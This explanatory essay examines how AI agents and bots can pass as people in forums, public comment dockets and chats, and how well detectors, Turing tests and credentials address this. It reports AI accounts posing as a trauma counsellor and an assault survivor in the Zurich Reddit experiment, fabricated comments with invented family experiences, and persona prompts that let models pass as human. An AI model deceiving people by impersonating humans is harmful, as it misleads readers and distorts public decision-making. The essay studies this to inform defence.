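# Keeping human discourse identifiable when AI agents can pass for people

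## What would it mean to know that a person is speaking?

A conversational agent is a language-model system that reads, replies and acts over many turns, with or without human supervision. Such agents can now take part in written discussions without the other participants noticing that they aren't people, and a single operator could run thousands of them under different names. This is a practical problem wherever someone relies on what people say in writing, as in web forums, opinion polls and the comment periods in which regulators collect views on a draft rule. Engineers, platforms and legislators have proposed several ways to keep human contributions recognisable. Whether any of them works depends on which of several questions one means by "is this a person?"

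One docket from Southern California raises all of them. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates the air for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emailed comments had opposed the rules, while most agenda items draw fewer than ten comments. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff later wrote to 172 of the people named on the comments. Of the five who answered, two had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. Several messages under different names had come from one email address at CiviClick, an advocacy software firm, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted.

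Three of the five replies were denials, but five is a very small number, and someone who discovers a letter in their name may have more reason to reply than someone who sent one and forgot about it. The agency said it could draw no definitive conclusion. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, but its chief executive denies that the firm used AI in this campaign. He had earlier described outreach to more than half a million people in the region, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign and did not answer when the newspaper asked who had paid for it.

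Reading the letters does little to show whether the people named on them chose to send them. A batch of opposing mail from three days in May 2025, which South Coast AQMD (2025) put online, mixes short, angry notes containing typing errors with copies of one long letter, repeated almost word for word under different names. The emails would look the same whether residents clicked a button to send a template they agreed with, which is an old and ordinary way of lobbying, or somebody sent it for them without asking.

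### Four separate facts

Someone who doubts one of those letters may want to know who composed the words, who controls the account that sent them, how many people are behind the set of accounts, or on whose behalf they speak. The answers can now vary independently, but people treat these as one question, partly because one answer used to imply the others. A handwritten letter from a resident was usually the work of one resident with a grievance.

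Most public worry is about composition. A bot is an account whose posts software produces or sends, but researchers disagree about exactly which accounts the term covers. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, count any account that is wholly or partly automated. This includes "cyborgs", accounts that software runs until a human steps in to avoid detection. An account run by a conversational agent is also a bot, and it can argue back. In an experiment that came to light in 2025, researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich used AI to post more than a thousand comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that the invented authors included a trauma counsellor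 and a survivor of sexual assault. The researchers wrote in a draft paper, quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have produced the comments.

A reader who knows that a machine wrote a post, perhaps because its author left a chatbot's stock phrase in the text, still knows little else about it. A resident with limited English may have asked a chatbot to phrase a complaint, read it over and meant every word. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) mostly warns about AI agents, but it allows that such tools might help people take part who are kept out by language or lack of time, if the tools are openly disclosed and don't impersonate anyone. The same text could also come from an account that no person is speaking through.

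A discussion needs sincerity here, and whether a person or a machine wrote a comment is only a rough guide to it. A comment describing what a rule did to the writer's family is evidence only if the family exists. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) describes an early test that showed how easily such accounts can be invented. Max Weiss submitted machine-written comments on a proposed US Medicaid waiver, some with made-up family experiences, until they formed more than half of the 1,810 comments on the docket. He then withdrew them. People can also invent such experiences without a machine. A comment that points out an arithmetical error in a draft rule is useful whoever or whatever wrote it.

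Control of an account matters for accountability. A forum that bans someone for abuse needs a person to ban, and a reader who asks a follow-up question wants an answer from whoever made the claim. Even a moderator who has checked the account holder's passport cannot tell whether that person writes the posts or pastes them in, has forty more accounts under friends' names, or is being paid by an employer to post.

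The term "sock puppet" can describe one of several accounts run by the same person. It ordinarily means a false identity that someone uses to deceive others, but Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, define it more broadly as any account whose controller (the "puppetmaster") has at least one other account. They searched nine online comment communities for accounts that shared internet addresses, posting times and discussions, and identified 3,656 sock puppets in 1,623 groups. This is about as close as one gets to knowing only how many people are behind a set of accounts, because the researchers could infer that two or three accounts had one owner without learning the owner's name or motive. Some of those owners may have had innocent reasons. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) also says that not all sock puppets are malicious, and adds that humanlike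 text generation is blurring the line between sock puppets and bots.

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants in a system that counts them. *The Sybil Attack*, a computer science paper by Douceur about networks of machines that back up each other's work, introduced the term. It distinguishes entities, the real participants, from identities, the names under which they appear, and shows why a system with no trusted authority cannot ensure that each entity has only one identity. Such a system has to test newcomers itself or rely on those it has already admitted to vouch for them. To establish that two names belong to two participants, it must set a task that one participant could not do alone, so an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten. If the tests come one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources each time and pass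 as any number of participants. A forum that gives each new member a puzzle has this weakness, since one person can come back and solve it again. Vouching also fails, because an attacker who holds as many accepted names as the rules require for a recommendation can use them to recommend any number of others.

Not knowing whether a person is speaking undermines equal weight, because any process that counts voices, formally or in the reader's head, assumes that each belongs to a different person. Schroeder and colleagues relate this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that pooled judgments can beat those of experts, which holds only if people judge independently. Counts can also be wrong without bots or fake letters. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the US government's comment site, could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and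 the site added that figure to the docket's public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one docket, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules, when the true figure was a little over 164,000.

Readers who know that a person is speaking may still not know whose interests that person serves. Astroturfing means making a paid or centrally run campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) stresses that every statement in such a campaign may be true, and that the campaign deceives people by making its support look independent. The paper studies South Korea's 2012 presidential election, in which agents of the National Intelligence Service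 ran 1,008 Twitter accounts later identified in court proceedings. Human staff took part in that campaign, and one agent in such an operation may handle dozens or even hundreds of accounts.

If one paid person runs fifty accounts and types every post, a perfect bot detector would correctly call all fifty human, but a reader who relied on it would still mistake one hired voice for fifty citizens. It is common, and mostly harmless, for readers to know whom an account speaks for but not who wrote its posts. For example, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) note in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* that staffers often run the accounts of members of Congress and the UK Parliament. Readers want to know who sponsors a message so they can allow for the sponsor's interests. When state senator Ben Allen called for an investigation of the South Coast comments,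 he said Californians deserved to know who was behind them "and whose interests they were serving" (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026).

Making everybody show identity papers before they speak would establish most of this, but the loss of anonymity would do serious harm. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that people under oppressive governments can state their opinions only because nobody can trace them. An employee criticising a company in a small town also depends on anonymity, though less is at stake. Adler and colleagues concede that anonymity has also made deceptive misuse hard to punish. But the four facts require less than a full identity. Counting people fairly requires knowing that two accounts belong to two people, but not who they are. Barring an abuser requires preventing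 their return, which a lasting pseudonym can do if each person gets only one. Judging a sponsor's interest requires the sponsor's name, but not the speaker's.

### How often a flag is right

Much of the effort so far has gone into detectors, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text or runs an account. Three numbers describe how a detector performs. The true positive rate is the share of machine cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of human cases it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all texts or accounts that come from machines. It depends on where the detector is used, so improving the software doesn't change it.

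Anyone deciding what to do about a flagged account needs a fourth number, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots. With *b* for the base rate, *T* for the true positive rate and *F* for the false positive rate, it is

*b* × *T* / (*b* × *T* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

The top of the fraction is the bots that the detector catches. The bottom is everything it flags, bots and people together. Take a forum of 10,000 accounts where 5% are bots, and a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people:

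| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bots | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| People | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Of the 925 flagged accounts, 450 are bots, so a flag is right 49% of the time. A moderator who deleted every flagged account would remove more people than bots, because people outnumber bots nineteen to one and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. The detector is still useful, since bots make up about half a percent of the accounts it doesn't flag, compared with 5% of all accounts. Such a flag can justify a second look, but it is a poor basis for deleting someone's comment or publicly calling them a bot. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to make that accusation deliberately to discredit opponents.

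Published test results can hide this, because researchers often test on samples with a much larger share of machine or campaign accounts than the real setting contains. Schoch and colleagues looked for accounts that posted or reposted identical messages within one minute of each other. In the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, that rule caught more than 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of an equally large group of ordinary users, so about 99% of the flags were correct. If only 5% of accounts belonged to a campaign, the same detection and error rates would make 81% of flags correct. If 1% did, 45% would be correct.

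Nobody knows the base rate, because bot operators hide and, as Cresci and colleagues observe, researchers have no way to draw a random sample of all bots. The error rates are also less reliable than they look, because they depend on how "bot" is defined. If a detector's designers count cyborgs as bots but an evaluator labels them human, each cyborg the detector finds counts as a false positive.

The share of passages a detector flags also isn't the base rate. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran a detector called Pangram over filings in two proceedings at the US Federal Communications Commission. It flagged 45 of 972 passages in one (4.6%) and 11 of 919 in the other (1.2%). A detector with the 5% false positive rate of the example above would flag a larger share than either, even if people had written every passage. With illustrative rates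 of 1% for false positives and 90% for true positives, which are not Pangram's own, the same counts would imply that machines wrote about 4% of the passages in the first proceeding and 0.2% in the second. Low counts like these therefore mean little without knowing the detector's false positive rate.

### Four kinds of remedy

Analysts can look for signs of a machine or a hidden coordinator in the text, the timing of posts or the links among accounts. Developers can mark machine output, for instance with a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with the right key can later detect. A government or another trusted body can issue each person a limited number of personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person without revealing who. Platforms and legislatures can set rules for accounts, such as requiring a visible label on automated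 ones, limiting how many one person may hold, or requiring them to name whoever is paying.

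## How well did bot detection work before language models?

Early social media bots did simple things, such as reposting everything from a fixed list of sources (Ferrara, 2022, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*). Researchers studied them mostly on Twitter, where public data was easy to collect. The detector they used most was Botometer, which a group at Indiana University released in 2014 as BotOrNot. Its developers later reported almost perfect accuracy, but an outside test found that about four in ten of the accounts it flagged were people. Both results can be right because the tests used different accounts and measured different things.

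### How Botometer scored an account

Botometer was a supervised detector, meaning that its developers trained it on accounts already labelled as bots or people. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) started with about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. The bots came from honeypots, decoy accounts that other researchers had set up to attract spammers. For each account, the software collected up to 200 of its recent posts and up to 100 posts mentioning it, and turned them into 1,150 numbers called features. Some features described the profile, such as the account's age or the number of digits in its name. Others covered the gaps between posts, the network of accounts it reposted and mentioned, and the text, including its parts of speech and emotional tone.

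The training algorithm, a random forest, builds many decision trees from these features. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions (is the account less than a month old? does it repost more than it writes?) that ends in a vote for "bot" or "human". Together, the votes give a score between 0 and 1. Anyone counting bots has to choose a threshold and treat every account that scores above it as a bot.

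*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) explains that an account scoring 0.7 looks more like the bots in the training data than one scoring 0.3, but does not necessarily have a 70% chance of being a bot. To discourage that misreading, the developers changed the scale on their website to run from 0 to 5. They also added the share of accounts at or above a given score that are bots, which they can calculate only by assuming a base rate.

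Developers usually reported accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the honeypot data, the detector's AUC was 0.95. Varol and colleagues then had 3,000 newer accounts, sampled evenly across the range of scores, labelled by hand. On these accounts, its AUC was 0.85. The honeypot bots had mostly scored around 0.9, but the newer bots clustered around 0.6, closer to people. Retraining the detector on both sets raised the AUC to 0.94.

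Those hand labels were rough. The annotators spent about half a minute on each account, worked from examples instead of precise instructions, and agreed with each other 75% of the time. A detector trained on their labels also learns any mistakes they made consistently.

### What an outside test found

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots openly described themselves as automated. They added the hand-labelled accounts that Botometer's developers had published, for a total of 4,134 usable accounts in five datasets and two languages. They requested Botometer scores for these accounts every day for three months in 2019.

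Botometer separated the American politicians from the bots well, with an AUC of 0.93. The AUC was 0.77 with German politicians instead, and 0.85 for all the data together. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, to imitate Twitter as a whole, and applied a threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study. Of the accounts that scored above the threshold, 41% were people, and about 80% of the bots scored below it.

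These figures imply a false positive rate of only about 2.5%, not 41%. In a population of 10,000 accounts, the detector would flag roughly 300 of the 1,500 bots and 200 of the 8,500 people. An estimate based on the flagged accounts would therefore be that about 5% of accounts were bots, when the true figure was 15%. Raising the threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct, but the detector then misses more bots, so no single threshold gives both reliable flags and a reliable count.

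When Botometer was tested on German politicians and the new bots, 76% of the accounts it flagged were people, and it missed about 90% of the bots. The study that used the 0.76 threshold had concluded that 9.9% of the followers of German parties' national accounts were bots. If Botometer misclassified human followers as often as it misclassified politicians, it would have flagged between 5% and 6% of the followers even if all of them were human. The comparison is rough because followers and politicians use Twitter differently, but it makes the 9.9% estimate hard to rely on.

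Over the three months, scores also crossed the threshold at least once for 27% of the newly collected bots, 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Some change is inevitable because the tool uses an account's latest posts, but it means that two researchers studying the same accounts a week apart could get different lists of bots, and neither could easily reproduce the other's.

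Botometer's developers objected that some of the German politicians might have been using automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who had scored above the threshold and found one who was, to forward her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly posted. A stronger objection is that the test covered version 3, and version 4 performed better. But the developers had also added the politicians and bots that the critics had used to version 4's training data, so good results on those accounts are now weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

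### Why the benchmarks were so easy

Version 4 reached an AUC of 0.99 on its developers' collection of labelled datasets. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to discount such scores. The researchers had set out to study harmful information and only needed to remove bots from their data. According to Walsh, in *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*, they ran an ordinary machine learning model on a public dataset, got 99% accuracy at once and assumed they had made a mistake.

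Researchers could separate bots from people with 98% accuracy on one of the most widely used datasets by checking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake". The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had found them by searching for that word. A complex model trained on the same data could score almost perfectly by learning this quirk of how the accounts were collected, and nobody would notice from the score.

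Other datasets had similar leaks. In one, classifying accounts only by whether Twitter had verified them was 82% accurate, five percentage points below the best published model. The dataset's creators had started from well-known verified users and had automatically labelled every verified account human. In another, much of the accuracy came from the date the account was created. The researchers had caught active spammers, which Twitter tends to remove quickly, so most of the bots were new. Hays and colleagues offered these rules as evidence that a model could do well with little information about bots, not as detectors.

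A real difference between bots and people should carry over from one dataset to the next. To test this, researchers trained models on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of bots and the percentage of people that a model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%. In seven of the ten cases, the models scored between 52% and 62%. In the other three, they scored 77% to 84%, but those datasets shared accounts with the training data or had been collected in similar ways.

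This is why a published accuracy of 99% is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on the next account a moderator sees. Researchers usually test a detector on labelled accounts held back from training, but those accounts come from the same collection and share its accidental patterns, which the moderator's accounts lack. A better test uses accounts that someone else collected later and for another purpose, and most detectors did much worse on those.

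Cresci and colleagues rejected much of this criticism. They had their own work to defend, since two of them had helped develop Botometer and Cresci had led the creation of the "earthquake" dataset. They call it unfair to compare a trivial rule fitted to one dataset with a general detector, and they point out that the experiments covered only supervised methods. They also say researchers had warned about poor generalisation for years. They think a dataset's peculiarities come mostly from the bots themselves, because one operator tends to create many similar accounts.

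Cresci and colleagues are right that the weakness was known, as the drop to 0.85 in 2017 shows, and that Hays and colleagues had not tested every kind of detector. But similarity among the bots can't explain the earthquake rule, because the telltale word was in the human accounts. The difficulty of sampling hidden bots also doesn't make a high score on a bad sample more informative. The two sides are close on the practical question. Cresci and colleagues list among the misconceptions the beliefs that bot detection is solved, that it can easily be improved, that all bots are alike and that any detector can find every type, and Hays and colleagues would have little reason to defend any of these.

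### How many bots were there?

Varol and colleagues estimated that 9% to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots, depending on the data used to train their detector. Training on the old honeypot bots gave 9%, training on the newer hand-labelled accounts gave up to 15%, and mixtures of the two gave estimates in between. They thought even 15% might be too low, since their annotators could have mistaken sophisticated bots for people.

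The estimate could also have been too high. After weighting the results to match the population, they found that the honeypot-trained detector agreed with the human labels for 86% of accounts. By their own standard, it therefore misclassified 14%, about as many accounts as the largest estimate of the bot population. Missed bots and wrongly flagged people partly cancel out in a total, so the estimate could still be close, but the data don't show that they cancelled exactly. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had to use the 15% in their own simulation because no independent figure existed.

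The question became expensive in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion and then tried to withdraw, arguing that the company had understated its false accounts. Twitter set out its method in a court filing, which appears in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022). The competing numbers measured different things:

| Estimate | Accounts counted | Method |
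| --- | --- | --- |
| 9–15% bots | About 14 million accounts that had posted at least 90 times in three months | Botometer scores and a threshold, by Varol and colleagues |
| Under 5% false or spam | Accounts that logged in on a given day and could be shown advertising | Twitter's staff reviewed about 9,000 sampled accounts a quarter |
| 33% false or spam | "Visible" accounts in early July 2022 | Musk's experts ran Botometer on a stream of public activity |

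The estimate of "9 to 15%" for bots and Twitter's figure of "under 5%" for false or spam accounts could both have been true, because they used different definitions. An automated weather feed is a bot but isn't spam, and a fake profile that somebody runs by hand isn't a bot. Twitter also counted only the accounts left after its systems had removed the spam they caught, and it included people who logged in to read but never posted.

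Musk's objection that Twitter sampled only 100 accounts a day was one of his weaker ones. If Twitter chose the accounts at random, a quarterly sample of 9,000 would put a 5% estimate within about half a percentage point of what its reviewers would have found by checking every account. The reviewers' judgement was more doubtful, and a larger sample would not have corrected for any good fakes they failed to recognise. Twitter said they used private data as well as public posts, but it also told investors that the true number could be higher than its estimate.

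Musk's figure was worse. His experts' data included accounts that Twitter didn't count and left out most of the accounts it did, because people who only read don't show up in a stream of activity. Earlier that year, Botometer had also rated Musk's own account as highly likely to be a bot. The Independent's *Elon Musk is detecting Twitter bots with a tool* quotes Yang, who maintained Botometer, as saying the 33% figure "doesn't mean anything". Yang wasn't a neutral observer, since his biography at the Network Science Institute says he acted as the bot expert in the case. But his objection agrees with the advice his group had already published about thresholds.

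In August 2022 the judge ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts it had used for its estimate for the last quarter of 2021, and documents showing how it had chosen them. McCormick (2022), in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, called a broader request for data "absurdly broad" and left the two sides to agree on which of Musk's lawyers and data scientists could see the sample. Musk completed the purchase that October. Other researchers couldn't check the best evidence about the number of false accounts on Twitter, because it had gone to one litigant under confidentiality.

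Yang and Menczer argued in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022) that it makes little difference to most users whether the overall share of bots is 5% or 20%, because automated activity is concentrated in certain topics. They had found more of it in discussions of cryptocurrency than in discussions of cats.

Estimates for a particular discussion are more useful, but they need the same care. *BotPercent* (2023) put bots at about 8% to 14% of the users who liked, reposted or commented on two polls that Musk held after buying Twitter, and suggested that bots could have changed the results. They could have changed the vote on reinstating Donald Trump, which was 51.8% to 48.2%. The other poll, on whether Musk should step down as chief executive, went 57.5% to 42.5%. Even if 14% of those voters had been bots and had all voted with the majority, that side would still have won without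 them. No one outside Twitter knew who had voted, only who had liked, reposted or commented.

### How the developers meant it to be used

Yang and colleagues advised researchers to compare the distribution of scores between groups instead of judging individual accounts. If a threshold was unavoidable, they recommended choosing it by labeling some of the study's own accounts by hand, or repeating the analysis with several thresholds. The choice of threshold can change which group appears to have more bots. In their example, they collected 2,000 posts about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's shares. The cryptocurrencies had a larger share of posts from likely bots at a threshold of 0.5, but Apple had the larger share at 0.7. This happened because the cryptocurrency posts came from many accounts that looked somewhat automated, and the Apple posts from fewer that looked very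 automated.

They also asked people to stop using Botometer to call their opponents bots. The request was sensible, but the website scored any account a visitor typed in, and putting a number beside somebody's name encourages people to use it that way.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser doubted that comparing distributions solved the problem, because groups with the same proportion of bots could produce different distributions. They recommended checking samples of both flagged and unflagged accounts by hand. This is practical for a project with a few hundred accounts, but the need for manual checks makes a detector much less useful to someone with a million.

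### From single accounts to groups

Some researchers looked for groups of accounts that behaved too much alike, rather than judging whether each account looked automated. This approach doesn't require examples already labelled as bots. The software compares what accounts post, when they post it and whom they repost, and groups those that match more often than would be expected by chance. One such system, DeBot, looked for accounts whose activity was highly correlated over time. According to its website, as quoted by Ferrara, it had collected more than 730,000 bots by March 2017.

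Repeated matches make the method strong. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1% chance of posting in the same minute on any one occasion. Among 14 million accounts there are about 98 trillion pairs, so about 98 million pairs would match three times out of three by chance, but practically none would match ten times out of ten. Real people don't post independently, though. Thousands of them will post within a minute of a goal in a football match, so researchers have to allow for events and shared interests before they call a match suspicious.

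This method found many accounts because the campaigns of the period were crude. Operators pasted one message into hundreds of accounts, or had every account repost the same source within seconds. The one-minute rule that Schoch and colleagues used on government campaigns worked for this reason, and it caught accounts run by people as well as by software. Duplication could even expose a single account. In their cryptocurrency example, Yang and colleagues noticed one that had sent the same advertisement in reply to many posts.

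Group methods also had limits. Cresci and colleagues note that a detector built to find synchronised reposting would probably be useless against bots that only follow other accounts to make them look popular. An operator who knows the rule can evade it by varying the timing and wording of posts, and group methods can't detect a bot that acts alone. Researchers still have to set a threshold for how much similarity is too much. Accounts that act together may be a paid campaign or a fan club, so someone has to look at what they are doing before accusing them.

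Platforms also had the advantage of seeing the technical traces that accounts leave. If fifty accounts signed up from one internet address or with one phone number, the company could see it without reading their posts, though operators could disguise where their accounts came from by renting home internet connections. Twitter said in its court filing that it typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day, during or shortly after creation, and locked millions more each week when they failed a phone check or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. Twitter had a reason to present its defences favourably, but if its figures were accurate, outsiders were mostly studying the bots that had got past those defences.

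### What outsiders can no longer check

Researchers never had the internet addresses or phone numbers, but they could collect posts in bulk through Twitter's application programming interface (API). In February 2023 the company planned to end free access and charge at least $100 a month, according to WIRED's *Twitter's API crackdown will hit more than just bots* (2023). Musk said the charge would help to clear out bots, but it also applied to researchers counting bots. *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) says the high price of research access had made bot activity harder to study.

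Botometer depended on that access because it needed an account's recent posts to calculate a score. The research that exposed its faults depended on it too. Varol and colleagues had monitored about a tenth of all public posts for three months to find their 14 million accounts, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had requested fresh data every night. Old datasets remain available, but the bots in them are old, so researchers can't use them to test whether a detector works on the accounts active today.

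*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found that bot scores rose after Musk took over Twitter. But the researchers calculated all the scores after the takeover, when they could no longer score accounts that Twitter had banned or deleted, and this may have made the earlier period look cleaner than it was. They also couldn't tell whether more bots had arrived or more people had left. The company has records that could help settle both points, but outside researchers who want to check its claims have to buy whatever data it chooses to sell.

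## Can people tell a conversational agent from a person?

Someone who gets a message from a stranger usually can't see the account's internet address or how many other accounts share that address, so they have to judge by the conversation alone. In experiments with written chats, people's judgments are now about as accurate as chance, at least when the language model has been instructed to play a particular kind of person. People also mistake real people for machines.

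### The three-party test

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the standard experiment in 1950 as a way to judge whether machines could match human intelligence. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass for the human, and then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test with 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. The questioner saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that their speed wouldn't reveal which was the machine. The median conversation had eight messages.

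| System | Persona in its instructions? | Chosen as the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | Not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Questioners guessing at random would pick the real person 50% of the time. They picked the real person 77% of the time against ELIZA, which was included to check that they were trying, and 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona. Student questioners may have had an advantage because they could ask each other about slang or lunch spots on campus, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

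GPT-4.5's score of 73% is strange for a test of indistinguishability, because questioners would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict. They were evidently reacting to real differences between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses but misinterpreting them. Jones and Bergen think the test measures how well a witness fits the questioner's idea of a person, which a machine can do better than many people. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if, like GPT-4.5, they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

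In the version without a persona, the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the questioner that it was human, and gave it some recent news and details of the game. The persona version added instructions to write as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. This doubled GPT-4.5's score without any change to the model. GPT-4o's low score is therefore poor evidence that older models can't pass, since the researchers didn't give it a persona in this test. In an earlier test where it had one, it passed for human 77% of the time.

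The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so the result doesn't show how human a chatbot seems when nobody has asked it to pose as a person. But an operator of fake accounts could run the same tests in an afternoon.

### Earlier tests, longer talks and another language

People did a little better in earlier tests. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. When it was a bot, they were right 60% of the time. In Jones and Bergen's first, exploratory test, questioners judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of 855 games with its best prompt. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they gave each questioner a single partner for five minutes. GPT-4 passed for human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people only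 67%. At these rates, questioners would have been right about 56% of the time if half the partners had been people and half GPT-4.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the three-party test with conversations of exactly 15 minutes, which had a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Questioners chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Tripling the time helped questioners reject ELIZA but made little difference with LLaMa.

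Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish speakers to be better than Americans at telling a model from a person, because models are trained on much less Finnish text than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026 they had 36 people question another person and ChatGPT 5.2 together, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

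With so few games, the true accuracy of the players who reached a decision could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so the test can't rule out a moderate ability to tell the machine from the person. The players also averaged only about five questions each, despite the long games, and the researchers matched the length of the machine's answers to the person's, which removed a possible clue. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that speaking a smaller language protects people from being fooled.

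AI may be hardest to recognise in text. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), found that people generally did no better than chance at recognising AI-generated material, but did better with images than with text and best with voices. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges of spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time, but people on a text-only forum have no voices to judge.

### The clues people trust

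Questioners in the three-party test mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Questioners most often explained their verdicts by pointing to style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

Casual style was a particularly bad clue in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen found 23 judgements in which people cited colloquial language as a sign that an answer was human. Two were correct, 15 were wrong and the rest were undecided. In one game, the judge chose an answer partly because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, and rejected the person's answer, which recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. Language had been the most reliable clue in older experiments of this kind, where one group of people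 imitated another.

Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), who judged whole group discussions, said they had recognised AI by its politeness, neutrality, long explanations and lack of sarcasm or swearing. Chatbots often do write this way by default, but anyone who can name these habits can easily write a prompt telling the model to avoid them. When the Finnish researchers asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as human, it listed similar habits to avoid, including balanced arguments, textbook structure and constant friendly agreement.

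Questioners in the three-party test were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Few tried either approach, and those who did may have been better questioners anyway. Both approaches would also be awkward ways to open a conversation outside a test, where the other party might be a person who is grieving.

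People who asked about human experiences were 75% accurate in the 2024 test, but this strategy was among the least effective in the later one. The tests had different formats, so their results are only roughly comparable. Models have plenty of text about love and weather to draw on, but questions about a more specialised experience may still expose them. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model could use the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

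### The Reddit experiment

People in these tests knew that a machine might be present and were trying to find it, whereas forum users are usually thinking about the topic under discussion. The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, which ran from November 2024 to March 2025, gives some idea of what forum users notice. Users who post an opinion there award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

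The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how the accounts worked. Software assigned each suitable post at random to one of three conditions:

- Generic: language models saw only the post.
- Personalised: they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-aligned: a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

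The models wrote 16 drafts for each post, another model chose one in a knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. Generic comments earned deltas 17% of the time, personalised ones 18%, and community-aligned ones, which were designed to fit in with the forum, 9%. Comments by people earned them 3% of the time.

Those rates come from 478 posts, because the researchers excluded the posts that had since been deleted, more than half of the 1,061 they had answered. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. That is still well above 3%, so at least some users took the comments seriously enough to reconsider an opinion.

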